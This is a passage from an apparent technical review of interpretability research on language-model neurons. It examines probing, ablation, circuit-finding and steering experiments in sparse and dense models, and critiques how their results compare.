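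The swap replaces the scores of all active neurons in a layer at once. It shows that the choice of active neurons influences the answer, but not which neurons are responsible. The result could be the same whether "slow" depended on one neuron in the second layer or on a combination of thirty.

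## Probing, ablation and steering: do the neurons do what their descriptions say?

Most of the scores in earlier sections measure how well a description predicts when a neuron fires, but a neuron can match its description perfectly and still have little effect on what the model writes. Researchers use probing, ablation and steering to learn more about a neuron's role.

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that detects a known property of the text, such as being in French, from the activations of only k neurons. If k = 1 is enough, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that property. Ablation removes neurons by fixing their activations at zero or at their average, and measures how much the model's predictions change. Steering raises a neuron's activation and checks whether the generated text changes as expected from the neuron's description.

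A probe can find information in a neuron's activations even if the model never uses that information. Ablation can miss an important neuron if other neurons have the same effect. Steering can push a neuron to activations that never occur in ordinary text, where its effect may have little to do with its usual role.

### Reading properties off a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed seven dense language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties. Early layers represented many properties through combinations of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property. So some neurons had fairly clear meanings without added sparsity.

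Among later studies, the chess experiments of Yang and colleagues come closest to using probes to compare a ReLU model with a matching dense model. Their coverage score works like a probe with k = 1, because it picks the best single neuron and cut-off for each fact about the board. The ReLU model scored slightly lower than the GELU model. Herbst and colleagues did use sparse probes, but to compare mixtures of experts with dense models, which doesn't isolate the effect of activation sparsity. Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Takahashi and colleagues report sparse probes of their top-k models.

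Probes with k = 1 can also underrate a sparse layer. Suppose a wide layer has four neurons for loud sounds, each of which fires on a different quarter of the cases and on nothing else. Each neuron alone has an F1 score of 0.4, because it misses three quarters of the cases. A dense neuron that fires on every loud sound, and equally often on something unrelated, scores 0.67. With k = 4, the sparse layer scores 1. A fair comparison would therefore report results for several values of k.

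### An eleven-neuron circuit

Korznikov and colleagues ran ablation tests on their main sparse model, which has five layers of 8,192 neurons and lets eight neurons per layer fire on a token. Their main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98.

The researchers looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of neurons that together produce this prediction. They ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of "eat" and added them with a beam search, which extends several promising sets at once. They then judged the circuit by two ratios:

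faithfulness = P(eat) with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero / P(eat) in the full model

completeness = P(eat) with the circuit's neurons set to zero / P(eat) in the full model

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Those neurons alone give "eat" a probability of about 0.94, and removing them lowers it to about 0.19.

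The circuit is also easy to interpret. Some neurons in the first layer fire on "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to a character's hunger or to a name, and neurons in the last three layers promote "eat". When the researchers clamped the hunger neuron to −5 times its activation, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. This is good evidence that the neuron's output is related to eating. But a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative in normal operation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the model normally depends on the neuron.

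As a control, the researchers removed 11 random neurons, which left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. This control is very easy to pass, because the prompt has about ten tokens and at most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons fire on it. A random set of 11 would include at least one of those only about one time in ten. Removing 11 active neurons chosen at random would test the circuit better.

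Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts whose next word the model predicts with a probability above 0.8. For 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95. The median circuit size, including the first example, was 12 neurons.

| Prompt | Next word | Neurons needed for 0.95 faithfulness | Probability left after removing them, as a share of the original |
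|---|---|---|---|
| She brushed her hair and looked in the | mirror | 3 | 90% |
| Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to | eat | 11 | 20% |
| He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner | table | 19 | 1% |
| She put on her shoes and ran out the | door | 49 | 2% |
| He wrapped the gift in colorful shiny | paper | More than 50 | Not applicable |

Of the 15 circuits that reached the target, removing six of them left more than a fifth of the original probability. The "mirror" circuit is the extreme case, since its three neurons are enough to produce the word but removing them barely affects the prediction. Korznikov and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with other neurons supporting the same word. It could also mean that this prediction depends little on MLP neurons, because attention and the embeddings stay in place during the test. Reporting the probability of "mirror"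 with every MLP neuron set to zero would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers also chose each circuit on the same prompt they used to test it. A search through thousands of neurons can find a set that raises the probability of the right word without being how the model normally produces it. Faithfulness above 1 illustrates this problem. For "The cat saw a mouse and started to", the best 20 neurons give "chase" a higher probability than the whole model does, because the neurons left out lower it on balance.

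Korznikov and colleagues did not run this test on any of their dense twins, so we can't tell from the median of 12 neurons whether sparsity made the circuits smaller.

### Circuits in a dense model

Researchers have often assumed that dense neurons make a poor basis for circuits and have used sparse autoencoder units instead. Arora and colleagues argue that this assumption rests partly on a poor comparison. Earlier studies compared autoencoder units with the coordinates of an MLP's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. That vector has no privileged basis, unlike the neuron activations that the layer combines to produce it.

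They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has dense SwiGLU layers, using sentences that test subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which calls for "does". They measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

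To find the neurons responsible, the researchers gave each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to that difference. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The 0.2 is a gradient, which gives an accurate estimate only for small changes in activation. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, but it is slow and can be noisy in deep models.

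Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which calculates the gradient once on a simplified version of the model. For a given input, RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the sigmoid inside SiLU as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If a gated neuron multiplies a gate of 2 by a second factor of 3, its activation is 6, but a plain gradient calculation credits 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. Halving credits 3 to each factor, for the correct total of 6. The researchers used the simplified model only to rank the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

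Switching from MLP outputs to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, autoencoder units still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but RelP removed this difference. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and according to the abstract, controlling the model's behaviour takes roughly 100. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

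This makes it harder to credit activation sparsity for compact circuits, because ordinary dense models have them too. If someone relufied Llama and found that 100 neurons controlled verb agreement, that might be no improvement on the original model. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have helped models pack in more features without losing sparsity, which would be an unintended benefit for interpretability.

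But a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand. Each of the 200 neurons could have several unrelated meanings in other texts, only one of which would matter for verb agreement. The researchers say that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They came closer to testing descriptions in a second experiment, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, RelP found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions from the Transluce project and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the direction the descriptions suggested. For example,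 suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Scaling this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, which is strong evidence for this dense neuron's description. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and chose the scaling factor for each group, so the results don't show how often a typical neuron's description would pass this kind of test.

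### Why 12 neurons and 100 neurons don't compare

The two studies use different models, tasks and rules for counting neurons, so comparing them doesn't establish that sparse models need about a tenth as many neurons per behaviour.

| | Sparse Transformer | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 layers, trained on children's stories | 32 layers, trained on general text |
| Behaviour | One next word after one prompt | Singular or plural verbs in a family of sentences |
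| Unit counted | A neuron | A neuron at one token position |
| Ablated neurons set to | Zero | Their average activation |
| Faithfulness | Share of the word's original probability | Share of the original logit difference, after subtracting what remains with all units ablated |
| Choosing the circuit | Search on the same prompt used for testing | 300 pairs of sentences, with 40 others for testing |

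Whether an ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero or to its average matters little if the neuron fires on one token in a thousand, since its average is close to zero. The choice can matter much more in a dense SwiGLU layer. The two circuits are almost the same size as a share of the whole model, with 12 of 40,960 neurons (0.03 percent) against 100 of 458,752 (0.02 percent). We can conclude little from either this similarity or the gap between the raw counts. Running the same search on a sparse model and its dense twin would give a useful comparison.

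### Steering a single unit

Takahashi and colleagues used steering to test the units of their top-k model. These units are not MLP neurons, so the results are only indirect evidence about models made sparse for speed.

The researchers looked for units with low semantic entropy, examined the tokens that activated each one most on average, and labeled each unit by hand, with labels such as "work" or "history". They then added a constant, usually between 5 and 30, to one unit's pre-activation at every token while the model continued the prompt "Once upon a time,". Exactly 64 units can stay active, so forcing one into the top 64 also pushes another out.

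| Label | What the steered model wrote |
|---|---|
| None (no steering) | A story opening about two brothers |
| Work | A power plant, then a repetitive passage about an engine driving an engine |
| Number | Strings of number words such as "five" and "fourteen", with no sentences |
| History | A passage about what the Romans and Greeks called "primitive" |
| Science | A story in which scientists try to understand a changing world |

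The "history" and "science" texts fit their labels and remain readable. The "number" unit clearly promotes number words but also breaks the grammar, which suggests that the added constant was too large for that unit. The printed sample for "work" is about engines and power and never uses the word "work", so the unit might respond to work in the physical sense, or the label might be too loose.

Each result is one sample from one prompt, generated partly at random. The paper doesn't give a success rate or compare the steered units with random units or with those of the dense twin. The researchers also chose units they expected to work. To measure how reliable the labels are, researchers could steer many randomly chosen units several times each and ask a judge to match the texts to the labels without knowing which unit produced each text. Schug's patching test avoided hand-picked units, but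 only by swapping a layer's whole active set.

Steering late in a network is also a fairly weak test of a unit's meaning. The "work" unit is in layer 22 of 24. If a unit that late connects almost directly to certain output words, turning it up will produce those words, whatever makes it fire in ordinary text. A good test of a description should therefore check both the texts that activate the unit and the texts it promotes.

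### Making the weights sparse instead

The models in OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* are mainly limited in how many connections each neuron has, not in how many neurons fire. OpenAI trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron reads from and writes to just a few coordinates of the residual stream. It could still fire often. For example, a neuron with four nonzero input weights could fire on half of all tokens.

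The post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that sparse weights guarantee that neurons interact with few other parts of the model, with no small interfering weights left over. But the OpenAI researchers estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently.

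Unlike Korznikov and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers also ran their circuit test on a dense model with the same pretraining loss as their weight-sparse model. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the task loss below a target, and replaced the removed parts with their average activations. Circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense model.

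That figure counts connections, not neurons. Suppose a circuit keeps ten neurons and 20 coordinates of the residual stream. In a dense model, every neuron has a weight for every coordinate, so the circuit has 200 input connections. In a sparse model where each neuron has nonzero weights for only three of those coordinates, the same ten neurons have 30. Part of a large gap in connections therefore comes from the sparse weights themselves, and it doesn't imply an equally large gap in the number of neurons.

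The strongest evidence that the researchers understood a circuit came from predicting its mistakes. One model decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did start to close long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also fooled it, as they expected. A description that predicts new errors has passed a harder test than one that fits the examples it came from. (This circuit relies on attention, not on MLP neurons.)

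*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's own computations. Any method that searches for the smallest set of parts that can do a task runs this risk, because the set it finds may do the task in a way the full model doesn't. The beam search in the Sparse Transformer has the same risk.

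In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) described single weights, so they didn't have to choose tasks in advance. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions that pick out such tokens, for example by checking for a digit. They then restored the weight only on tokens that a function picked out.

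Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only at digits reduces that increase to 0.0001. The function that selects digits has then recovered 90 percent of the effect, and restoring the weight everywhere except at digits should recover little, say 10 percent. A function passes if it recovers at least 75 percent, its opposite recovers at most 25 percent, and it applies to no more than half of all tokens. The researchers tried many functions per weight and kept the best, which could have matched by chance, so they tested it again on fresh text.

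| Model | Passes on the text used to write the function | Passes on fresh text | Passes reliably across ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The share of nonzero weights that pass reliably is about six times higher in the sparse model. Part of the gap may come from the size of each weight's effect. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, and few of them have enough influence on their own for anyone to describe when they matter. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

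The OpenAI researchers also made activations in the weight-sparse models somewhat sparse. Everywhere the circuits have parts, including the MLP neurons, they kept only the largest quarter of activations and set the rest to zero. This is much milder than in the L1-trained models of Cetin and colleagues, where about 0.5 percent of MLP neurons fire. The OpenAI researchers found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between prediction quality and circuit size. Weight sparsity also let them keep more activations without neurons becoming polysemantic. In these models, then, more activation sparsity did not always improve interpretability, and the best level depended on how many connections each neuron had.
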